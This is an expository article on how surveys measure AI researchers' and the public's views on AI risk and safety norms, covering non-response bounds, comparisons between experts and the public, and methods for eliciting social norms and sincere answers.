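The main difficulty in surveying the public is recruitment. Probability panels choose whom to invite at random. Pew, for example, recruits its American Trends Panel mostly by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so nearly every US adult has some chance of being invited and nobody can join by volunteering. Opt-in panels rely on volunteers, who usually receive small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

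Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. Suppose people who sign up for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. An opt-in poll would then understate worry about AI, however carefully the pollster weighted it. Probability panels can have the same problem, because most of the people Pew writes to never join. Pew's response rate, counting refusals at every stage, is typically only about 3%. But random recruitment keeps out people who join several panels or click through surveys for the money.

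The margin of error also means less for an opt-in panel. AIPI reported a margin of 4.2 points for its June 2026 poll, which describes how much the results would vary if its respondents were a random sample. It doesn't account for differences in opinion between people who join opt-in panels and people who don't. This matters less when a pollster splits the sample at random to compare two wordings, because both halves will differ from the public in the same way, if they differ at all.

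### What researchers and the UK public agree on

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from 20 June to 22 July 2024 to find out whether they see the technology differently from the public. They took some of their questions from surveys of the UK public. Most of the comparisons below use a survey that the Office for National Statistics ran from July to October 2023. The question about training data comes from a poll that the firm Public First published in 2023.

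| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37% |
| Don't know (on permission) | 5% | 25% |

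The public and the researchers disagree sharply about benefits but are much closer on harms. Their top three choices from a list of harms were the same: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. After those three, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social interaction.

People can share worries without sharing a norm, so the question about permission is more useful here because it asks what companies should be allowed to do. Researchers seem more supportive of requiring explicit permission, but far more of the public had no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, about half of the public (37 out of 75) and between 45% and 50% of researchers wanted the requirement. Neither group had a majority for it, and the two may be similarly divided over it.

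The comparison is less direct than it appears in the table, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered up to a year after the public did. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial divergence between the UK-based researchers and the rest on major issues, which partly addresses this problem. They also warn that researchers may interpret the same words more technically than the public does.

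### Why a greatest worry can't show what people dismiss

O'Donovan and colleagues report in their abstract that only 3% of researchers "prioritise existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The figure comes from an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came to 3.4%.

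Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but each could name only one, so the figure doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously. It would be zero if every respondent thought existential risk a grave danger but worried slightly more about misinformation. Even the leading category, malicious use, reached only 10.6%, while jobs came to 7.1% and bias to 4.5%. If the 3% figure meant that researchers dismiss existential risk, the same reasoning would imply that 93% are unconcerned about jobs and 95% about bias.

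Ratings of each risk give a different impression. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 46% of researchers thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% said the same of AI making false information easier to spread. These results are consistent with the 3%, because many researchers can regard loss of control as a serious problem even though hardly any regard it as the most worrying one.

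The 3% also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They classed 4.0% of answers as concerning alignment and control (whether AI will do what people want) and 1.0% as concerning human disempowerment. Depending on how much the three categories overlap, between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Karanam, the main coder, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but adds that a larger group than the 3% worried about control or alignment.

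### How much non-response could hide

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey (7,595 of 99,516). Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. The survey doesn't show what the other 95.7% think. If their views differ from those of the people who answered, the results have non-response bias.

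We can calculate how large this error could be. Let r be the share of invited people whose answers the researchers analysed, p the share of those people who hold some view, and q the share who hold it among everyone else. The share among all the people invited is then

s = r × p + (1 − r) × q

A survey measures r and p but not q. Without further assumptions, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so s lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). These limits are called worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop them.

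Of those who responded, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. They make up r × p = 0.043 × 0.87, or about 3.7%, of everyone invited. If none of the nonrespondents agree, the share among everyone invited is about 4%. If they all agree, it is 3.7% plus 95.7%, or about 99%. The survey is therefore compatible with almost any level of support. The ordinary margin of error is only about one point because it covers only chance variation among people willing to answer.

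The distance between the bounds is always 1 − r, so inviting more people doesn't narrow them unless the response rate also rises. O'Donovan and colleagues believe that theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, but Schuett and colleagues' survey of 51 people has much narrower bounds.

| View | Share of invited people analysed | Support among them | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
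| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4.3% | 87% | 4% to 99% |
| AI safety research deserves more priority (AI Impacts, December 2024) | 8.0% | 72% | 6% to 98% |
| AGI labs should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities (Schuett and colleagues) | 55% | 98% | 54% to 99% |

Of the 92 experts Schuett and colleagues invited, 50 supported these evaluations, which would be a majority even if everyone who didn't respond disagreed. This is unusually strong evidence about those 92 people. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and this worst-case calculation doesn't cover experts they didn't invite. Choosing people by hand makes it easier to get answers but harder to say whom the answers represent.

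### Narrowing the range

Hardly anyone believes that everyone who ignored a survey invitation holds the opposite view from those who accepted it. Researchers can therefore narrow the range of possible results by assuming a limit on how far support differs between the two groups, then looking for evidence that the limit is reasonable. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research. If support among nonrespondents was within 20 points of that, support among everyone invited was between 54% and 90%. Support among nonrespondents would have to be below 48% for there to be no majority, so readers can judge whether a gap of more than 24 points is plausible.

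Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, sets out much of the relevant evidence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Raising the response rate is the most direct approach because it leaves less to assume about people who don't respond. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid participants about $50. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. By December 2024 the rate had fallen to 10%.

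Grace contrasts AI Impacts' 15% response rate with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only the responses analysed. Counting everyone who reached the end gives 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts' rate is still much higher, but even at 15%, the worst-case bounds on the share of all invited experts who hold a given view are 85 percentage points apart, because the other 85% could all hold it or all reject it.

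The wording of the invitation also matters, because people can only avoid a survey over its topic if they know what the topic is. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Some recipients may still have recognised AI Impacts or followed a link to earlier surveys. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any.

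AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many of the people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the population, so even if they were 20 points less likely than men to hold some view, correcting for their lower response rate would change the overall result by less than one point. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also took part less often, at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher probabilities of disaster, so their underrepresentation makes the group look less worried than it is.

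These corrections can't help if people of the same sex and background differ in their interest in AI risk. Grace therefore looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that a committed minority did not produce the 5%, but weaker evidence about non-respondents, because everyone in this group chose to take part.

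Worst-case reasoning is far more useful for people who quit partway, because only about 5% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 did so. Grace supposes that these were the least worried people, and that the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question about extinction. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% chance of extinction.

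One of the best ways to test whether reluctant researchers resemble willing ones is to pay some people much more than $50, which Grace says AI Impacts could still do. If those people were chosen at random and responded more often but gave the same answers, the two groups would probably be similar. Only 12 of tens of thousands of people used a short questionnaire for those who declined, and two of them said they declined partly to avoid the consequences they expected from such research.

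An event at Harvard University suggests how large the effect of self-selection could be. Its organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI and extinction are probably unusually worried about it. But the question also differed slightly, its answers were given as ranges, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

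It is unclear which way surveys of researchers are biased. Critics of AI Impacts suspect that worried people are more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both may be true, either of different surveys or of different people in the same survey.

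### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object to how AI Impacts frames its questions and to who answers them. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

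Grace had already answered several of these points in the FAQ. She agrees that the forecasts are rough and often inconsistent. In the latest survey, for example, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. She still thinks the forecasts are useful, because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because any policy on AI relies on some guess about the future. She adds that AI Impacts varied the wording of the extinction question and got medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. It also asked half the respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation before mentioning extinction.

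This is a good defence against the charge that one peculiar wording produced the result. It doesn't fully meet the complaint by O'Donovan and colleagues, because respondents to every version still have to estimate the probability of something like extinction. Grace also concedes that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers several outcomes, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. The open question used by O'Donovan and colleagues lets people raise whatever concerns them, but it doesn't measure how seriously they take concerns they don't raise. The dispute matters less for a study of norms, because probabilities are forecasts. Two of AI Impacts' less famous questions come closer to measuring what respondents think people ought to do.

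### More safety research, but no agreement on pace

In December 2024, 72% of researchers said AI safety research should have more or much more priority. There was no majority view on the speed of AI development. When researchers were asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9% since the previous survey.

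Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the same contrast a year earlier. Respondents to the October 2023 survey broadly agreed that safety research deserved more priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. The two results are compatible, because someone who wants AI to arrive sooner can still want more research on making it safe. At least 6% of respondents in December 2024 must have favoured both, since 72% and 34% add up to 106%, provided that both figures describe the same people.

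Non-response also matters more for the finding on pace than for the one on safety research. A majority would still favor safety research even if respondents differed fairly widely from non-respondents. On the question about pace, each side has 34%, so a difference of a few points could put either one ahead.

News coverage can easily present a majority view as unanimous. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME about the 2023 survey, said that although researchers' views vary widely, they "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research. Even in the later edition of the survey, more than a quarter of respondents did not ask for more safety research.

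In a newer poll, nearly 40% of 103 authors of AI papers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The news site Cybernews ran the poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This does not show a rise from the earlier 34%, because Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems rather than the global pace of AI, and the margin of error would be more than nine points even if the respondents were a random sample.

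### Experts who don't know the safety concepts

Machine learning experts may not know the ideas behind a safety norm. Field asked 111 experts how well they knew several terms. Of these experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the AI alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

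People who knew the terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. Concern could also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Recruiting respondents from different sources may also have exaggerated the pattern. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a fellowship, who were well informed and unusually worried. A stronger test would be to check whether the pattern holds among the other respondents alone.

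In one survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a norm about researchers' own conduct, and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risks are overstated may still believe that the people building the technology have a duty to consider them.

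### Matched questions and loose comparisons

Researchers comparing experts with the public should ideally ask both groups identically worded questions with the same answer options, in the same country and at about the same time. Pew came close when it surveyed 5,410 US adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 US-based experts from 14 August to 31 October. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Despite this disagreement, both groups wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan and colleagues note.

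Pew's expert sample is less certain to be representative than its public sample. Pew can weight the public sample to match the adult population, but it can't weight the expert sample the same way because nobody knows how AI experts as a whole break down by age, sex or employer.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to compare experts with the public in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2019 they surveyed 524 authors from two leading conferences, and they compared some of the answers with a 2018 survey of the US public. Strong majorities of the conference authors wanted more priority for safety research and thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication, a norm close to testing before release. These opinions date from before ChatGPT, so they are more useful as history than as evidence of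 what researchers think now.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which came from the same fieldwork, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Asking the same people again is a good way to tell a change of mind from a change in who responds. But the team reworded or altered many of the questions, which makes much of the data hard to compare, as AI Impacts notes in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

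Bao and colleagues compared the groups by their patterns of answers rather than one question at a time. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that puts respondents with similar combinations of answers into the same profile.

| Attitude to AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
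| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. Averaging their answers, or asking whether benefits outweigh risks, would hide this. People with this view might well support a testing rule without wanting to stop development, although Bao and colleagues' categories describe how people perceive AI and don't show what they think developers should do.

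The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks a standing group of scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters about AI's progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The comparison is fairly direct because both groups answered the same questions, but it covers forecasts rather than norms.

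Most claims that experts and the public agree rest on looser comparisons than these. In December 2024, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research, and in AIPI's June 2026 poll, 71% of likely voters supported a bill requiring safety tests. These similar percentages would not be evidence of a shared norm even if both samples were perfect, because one question was about research priorities and the other was about what the law should require. The surveys also sampled different populations, 18 months apart.

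None of the surveys described here used the same wording to ask researchers and the public about a rule on testing before release. Adding the three questions from the previous section to a probability panel and a survey of conference authors in the same month would allow that comparison at modest cost. It would also help to include a separate sample of company staff, however small, and to report how many people in each group were invited, how many answered and how many had no opinion.

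## Measuring what people believe others think

A survey can show that most researchers favour a rule without showing that any of them know that most others favour it. Social norms, as Bicchieri defines them, depend on what people expect of one another, so survey writers have to measure those expectations as well as people's own views.

### How a popular rule can fail to bind

In a made-up example, an AI company has 100 researchers and a rule that anyone who learns a model has skipped its test for dangerous capabilities should ask for a delay. Eighty of the researchers favour the rule, but the researchers guess, on average, that only 40 do. Of the supporters, 60 guess 30 and 20 guess 70. The 20 opponents all guess 40.

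Asking for a delay is awkward if nobody else wants one, so suppose that supporters ask only if they think at least half of the 100 agree with them. Twenty people then ask for a delay, and 60 others who want one say nothing. Anyone who judges opinion by counting the requests would put support at 20%, so even a guess of 30 would look too high. Nobody has lied, but the 60 stay silent because they underestimate support, and their silence seems to confirm that low estimate.

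This is pluralistic ignorance, because 80 of the 100 wrongly believe that only a minority favours the rule. The average error is 40 − 80, or −40 percentage points. The spread of the guesses also matters, because if half the supporters guessed 80 and half guessed 0, their average would still be 40, but 40 people would ask for a delay instead of 20.

If only their beliefs about colleagues' opinions had held supporters back, telling everyone that 80% favour the rule would bring all 80 supporters forward. It might not be enough for those who also want to see others ask first. *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* (Görges and Nosenzo, 2020) describes how such beliefs changed quickly in the UK. Before the 2020 lockdown law, most people approved of social distancing but thought that most others did not. After the law, their beliefs about others came to match what people actually thought, while their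 own views stayed the same. A law on testing might also show developers that others take the rule seriously, apart from any effect of its penalties, though few laws get as much attention as a lockdown.

### Asking for an estimate

The simplest way to measure what people believe others think is to ask, "Out of every 100 researchers at your company, how many think the company ought to test a model before release?" A survey can also ask how most colleagues would rate an action, such as releasing an untested model. Both questions are short, and neither requires administering payments.

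Respondents have little reason to think hard about their answers. Predicting other people's opinions takes more effort than reporting one's own, so some will just give their own. People also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In the invented company, both tendencies would push supporters' guesses up, so a plain question might miss some of the pluralistic ignorance.

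Other respondents may slant their answers to justify their own conduct. Görges and Nosenzo imagine someone who never wears a mask on the bus and tells a surveyor that other people find this acceptable. Similarly, an engineer who often approves releases before the tests finish could say that her colleagues find this acceptable.

Paying for correct guesses should help with both problems, but experiments have produced different results on how much it helps. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Plaß had UK participants divide £2.50 with another person, rate how appropriate a fair division was, and predict the most common rating. Those who could earn money for a correct prediction identified the majority view significantly more often. But Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*,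 found that payment made no significant difference to the average ratings of 751 US participants. Careless guesses can cancel out in an average, but they would still have made unpaid participants' ratings more varied, and the study found no systematic difference in variation.

Both experiments were about fair sharing, and most people already have a good idea of what others think about that. Payment probably matters more when respondents want a particular answer to be true. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) reviews a larger study in which payment reduced bias where people's self-serving motives conflicted with accuracy. AI company staff are likely to have such motives when they guess what their colleagues think of missed tests.

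### The two-step method

Researchers can pay for accurate predictions only if they know the right answer, so in 2009 Bicchieri and Xiao collected people's own opinions first. Participants read about a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. They said whether the divider should split the money approximately equally, then guessed how many others had said yes, and earned money if they were right. At an AI company, researchers could ask staff whether a colleague ought to request a delay after a missed test, then pay them for correctly guessing how many said yes.

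With both answers, researchers can look for pluralistic ignorance directly. In the invented company, the answers would be 80% and about 40%. Plaß found a mild gap of the same kind in every version of the experiment. People thought that others considered a fair share less appropriate than they did themselves. Another explanation for such gaps is that people report nobler opinions than they hold but are realistic about everyone else. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

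A yes-or-no question also loses detail, because someone who would delay a release by a day and someone who would cancel it both say yes. Charness and colleagues warn that asking what is "fair" may bring a different norm to mind from asking what someone "should" do. If participants regard all the options as neutral but have to name one as the right one, their answers can look like a shared norm where none exists. One remedy is to have people rate each action on a scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate, as Lane and colleagues did in a study that the review covers.

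### Whether image concerns distort the predictions

Participants in the two-step method predict what other people answered, which may differ from what those people think. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 staff favour the rule, and another 30 say they do only because they suspect that their manager will see the results. The survey records 80% support. An employee who anticipates this will guess 80 and collect the reward, although she knows that the real figure is about 50. The survey then appears to show that the norm is widely shared and that staff know it is, and the payment adds to the problem by rewarding her for predicting the distorted result.

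Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) tested how serious this problem is in *Measuring Norms*, a working paper revised in 2024. They ran pre-registered laboratory experiments with a variant of the dictator game and varied the threat of punishment by third-party monitors, which gave participants in one version a reason to misreport what they thought was right. The effect was relatively small and not statistically significant. Exploratory results suggested that awareness of the reasons to misreport matters. According to Charness and colleagues, Aycinena and colleagues conclude that the bias is a potential threat when participants know they have something to gain by misreporting and realise that the others do too.

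This is reassuring about anonymous surveys on everyday matters, but less so about surveys at AI companies, where staff probably know that their colleagues have reasons to sound cautious or loyal. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect. As a precaution, researchers can collect opinions from some employees and predictions from others, because people who have just given a less than candid answer are more likely to suspect that others did too. They can also check sincerity more directly, for example with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that uses people's predictions to reward honest answers.

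### Paying people to match one another

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a different task in 2013, a coordination task of the type now most widely used. Participants read about a situation and rate several possible actions on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money if their rating matches the most common one. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral category because participants might all choose it just to match. Participants don't have to reveal their private opinions, which helps with sensitive subjects.

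A version for AI companies could have researchers rate four responses to a missed test: releasing the model anyway, releasing it with a warning, running a quick test in-house, and waiting until outsiders have tested it. Rating all four is useful because groups can agree on the best action and still differ over how bad the others are. Krupka and Weber's participants considered an equal split of $10 the most appropriate whether the divider started with all the money or each player started with $5. But they judged leaving the other player with $1 to $4 much more harshly when each had started with $5, since that meant taking money. A separate group that played the two games for real also behaved differently in them. Similarly, two AI companies might both regard outside testing as best, while one treats skipping it as a minor lapse and the other as grounds for dismissal.

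The matching task alone can't reveal pluralistic ignorance, because participants never state their own views. In the invented company, most employees would probably rate a request for a delay as inappropriate, since they expect little support for it. Their ratings would reflect the pressure they feel quite accurately, but wouldn't show that 80% favour the rule. Researchers can fix this by also asking participants for their own opinions.

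It is also unclear which beliefs the task measures. To win, a participant has to guess what the others will guess, and they are doing the same, so anything conspicuous might help them match. Fallucchi and Nosenzo attached smiling and frowning faces to the ratings. Participants mostly ignored the faces, but when there was no clear norm they shifted towards the rating with the most eye-catching one. A second study by the same researchers did not replicate this shift. A legal threshold could have a similar effect. If a law covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, participants might rate the release of an untested $99 million model as appropriate only because the law gave them an obvious answer to match on. Lane and colleagues tested for this with laws such as speed limits and found little sign of it.

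A more practical problem is that participants can misunderstand the task. Huffman and colleagues found that about half of the participants in the Krupka-Weber task did so at first, perhaps because the instructions call for a personal judgment while participants are paid for matching other people's ratings. They had to answer a comprehension question correctly before continuing, but some may still have been unsure. Ratings from the Krupka-Weber task showed the smallest difference between the two games, while ratings from people who gave their own views without payment showed the largest.

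Those personal ratings also best predicted how people had behaved in the original experiments. But in another comparison, which Charness and colleagues review, the matching task predicted behaviour best. Huffman and colleagues warn against relying on personal ratings when a norm is controversial, because people then have more reason to give a socially desirable answer. Rules about AI releases are much more controversial than fair sharing, so the case for using personal ratings to measure norms about them is weaker.

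Whichever task researchers use, participants need to know whose opinions they are predicting. Charness and colleagues report that Republicans and Democrats applied their own party's norms in the matching task only when something in the experiment drew attention to their party. An AI researcher asked to match "other participants" might think of her team, her company or the whole industry.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used the matching task to study norms about AI with 2,658 people from representative samples in the UK and the US. Participants rated ways for a person, or a language model acting for that person, to divide money. They rated the model's offers as less appropriate than identical offers from a person, though the most common ratings were the same for both. They also thought it more appropriate for a person to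 reject an offer from a machine than one from another person. The study shows that researchers can run the task with large samples of the public, although it measured norms about how machines should behave in economic games, not about what developers should do.

### Recording how sure people are

A researcher who is certain that 40% of her colleagues favour a rule and one who has no idea may both answer "40%". To distinguish them, researchers can ask for a spread of guesses instead of one number. In one method that Charness and colleagues describe, participants distribute ten points across the answers that someone in an earlier group might have given, with more points for likelier answers. They then receive, in dollars,

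payment = 0.5 + p − 0.5 × S

where p is the share of points on the answer that turns out to be correct, and S is the sum of the squares of all the shares.

Suppose a participant thinks a colleague is equally likely to have said "delay the release" or "release with a warning". If she puts all ten points on one answer, she earns either $1 or nothing, an average of $0.50. If she puts five on each, p is 0.5 and S is 0.25 + 0.25, so she earns $0.75 whichever answer the colleague gave. She therefore does best by reporting her uncertainty honestly, at least if she cares only about her average earnings. People who dislike risk might spread their points more evenly than their beliefs justify.

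Schmidt had people spread tokens across the ratings in a version of the matching task, and found that uncertainty about a norm reduced compliance with it. When answers vary widely between people, there may also be two norms instead of one vague one. Görges and Nosenzo describe experiments in rural Kenya in which villagers, on average, considered it appropriate to share most of one's wealth, but a sizeable minority thought the opposite. Support for sharing came disproportionately from older and poorer people. Safety and product staff at an AI company might divide in a similar way, and the company-wide average would then describe neither group.

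### What language researchers expected of one another

The main evidence on how well AI researchers know one another's opinions comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, report that 480 people completed the survey in May and June 2022. They analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition.

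Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, although they could decline to take a side. They then predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of these bands. They gave $10 to charity for each respondent but did not reward accurate predictions, so this was the plain belief question, asked after respondents gave their own views.

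| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on related sciences | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
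| At least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | −19 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% | −6 |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% | +1 |

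The largest errors may reflect ignorance more than false belief. If every respondent had chosen the middle band, the average prediction would have been 50% for every statement. The errors would then have been only slightly larger than the actual ones, at 33 points instead of 30 on scaling and 32 instead of 29 on related sciences. Michael and colleagues mention this pull towards the middle as a possible explanation. It can't explain the predictions about linguistics and cognitive science, where most respondents held the view but the average prediction put them in the minority. Choosing the middle band would have produced an error of 11 points there instead of 19.

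The pull towards the middle also makes the small errors less impressive. For the statement closest to a safety norm, about releasing systems that people can easily misuse, the average prediction was only two points off. But the true figure was close to 50%, so uninformed guesses would have missed by only nine points. An average can also be accurate when individual predictions are not. If two-thirds of respondents had chosen the 60–80% band and the rest the 20–40% band, the average would still have been 57%, although nobody would have chosen the band that contained the true figure.

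Respondents predicted the views of the whole target group, but the "true" figures describe only the 5% who answered. For the 47% prediction about scaling to be right for the whole group, nearly 49% of non-respondents would have to agree with the statement, compared with 17% of respondents. That is a very large difference, but a smaller one could still account for part of the error. Many people heard about the survey through Twitter, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. Michael and colleagues note that respondents may have imagined a group with more people from industry, where enthusiasm for scaling is stronger, and that the United States was heavily over-represented and Asia under-represented.

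Even experts can find prediction tasks confusing. When respondents had to rank five possible sources of future progress by popularity, 20% put "other" first, although hardly anyone had chosen it. Michael and colleagues suspected that these people had ranked the answers backwards, so they reversed those rankings.

The survey ended about five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the progress of large models since then has probably changed opinions, particularly about scaling. Its figures now describe past opinion, but they remain useful as evidence that specialists who read one another's papers can misjudge what their field thinks by nearly 30 percentage points.

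### How wrong a whole public can be

Errors among the general public can be just as large and all in the same direction. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults to estimate what percentage of Americans supported four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a Green New Deal. They compared the estimates with actual support in surveys by a Yale University programme, which had used the same wording and polling firm in the same year. Actual support ranged from 66% to 80% across the policies, but the average estimates ranged from 37% to 43%. For the carbon tax, actual support was 67% and the average estimate was 37%.

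The pull towards the middle can't fully explain the underestimates here, because people with no idea would guess about 50%, and the average guesses were lower. Many respondents guessed about 50%, but many others guessed about 25%. Between 79% and 88% of the sample guessed too low, depending on the question.

Sparkman and colleagues argue that the wording can't have created the gap either, because a flattering description of a policy should raise both people's own support and their guesses about others' support. Their argument is less convincing for agreement bias, because someone who agrees with whatever a pollster suggests won't necessarily expect others to do so. But agreement bias would have to be large to explain the whole gap, accounting for around 30 points of the support for the carbon tax.

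Republicans' estimates were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats'. The false consensus effect would predict this, since Republicans were less likely to support the policies themselves. People who lived in more conservative states or followed conservative news also underestimated support more. These differences were small compared with the overall error, and Democrats also guessed below 50% on average. Respondents were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the country as a whole.

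This result is about climate opinion, so it doesn't show that Americans misjudge one another's views on AI. Support for AI rules might be easier to guess, because climate policy has divided the parties for decades, whereas the AI Policy Institute found majority support among Republicans for most of the AI rules it tested. But Sparkman and colleagues cite research suggesting that perceptions of public opinion lag behind real changes, especially when policy has not yet followed. If so, people may underestimate support for AI rules, since AI has become a public issue only recently. Congressional staffers' guesses may matter more than the public's. Sparkman and colleagues also cite a study in which many staffers underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts, and a similar mistake about AI testing could keep a popular bill from reaching a vote.

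## Checking whether people answer sincerely

A survey of opinions about AI safety is useful only if respondents mean what they say. Researchers can hide individual answers among others, add randomness to them, or pay for honesty, but most of these techniques make a survey less precise or harder to understand. It therefore helps to work out first who has a reason to answer falsely.

### Who has a reason to misreport

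Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts a person's answer only if four things are true. She has an audience in mind, such as an interviewer, her employer or even herself. She thinks the audience could work out her answer, at least roughly. She thinks it prefers a particular answer. And she expects a different answer to bring her some harm, such as embarrassment, a fine or the loss of her job.

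People who answer an anonymous online poll about AI have little reason to lie, since they may not know what the pollster wants to hear and the pollster can't do anything to them. They might still exaggerate their support for testing because they like to think of themselves as responsible. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) separates this concern for self-image from fear of material consequences and concern for what others think. An interviewer adds to the pressure, though not always by much. In a Norwegian experiment that the paper reviews, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone overreported voting, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

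An employee of an AI company could lose much more by answering sincerely. She may worry that her employer or colleagues will see her answer, even if she is promised anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth can identify 87% of the US population. A job title, team and start date could identify an employee just as easily.

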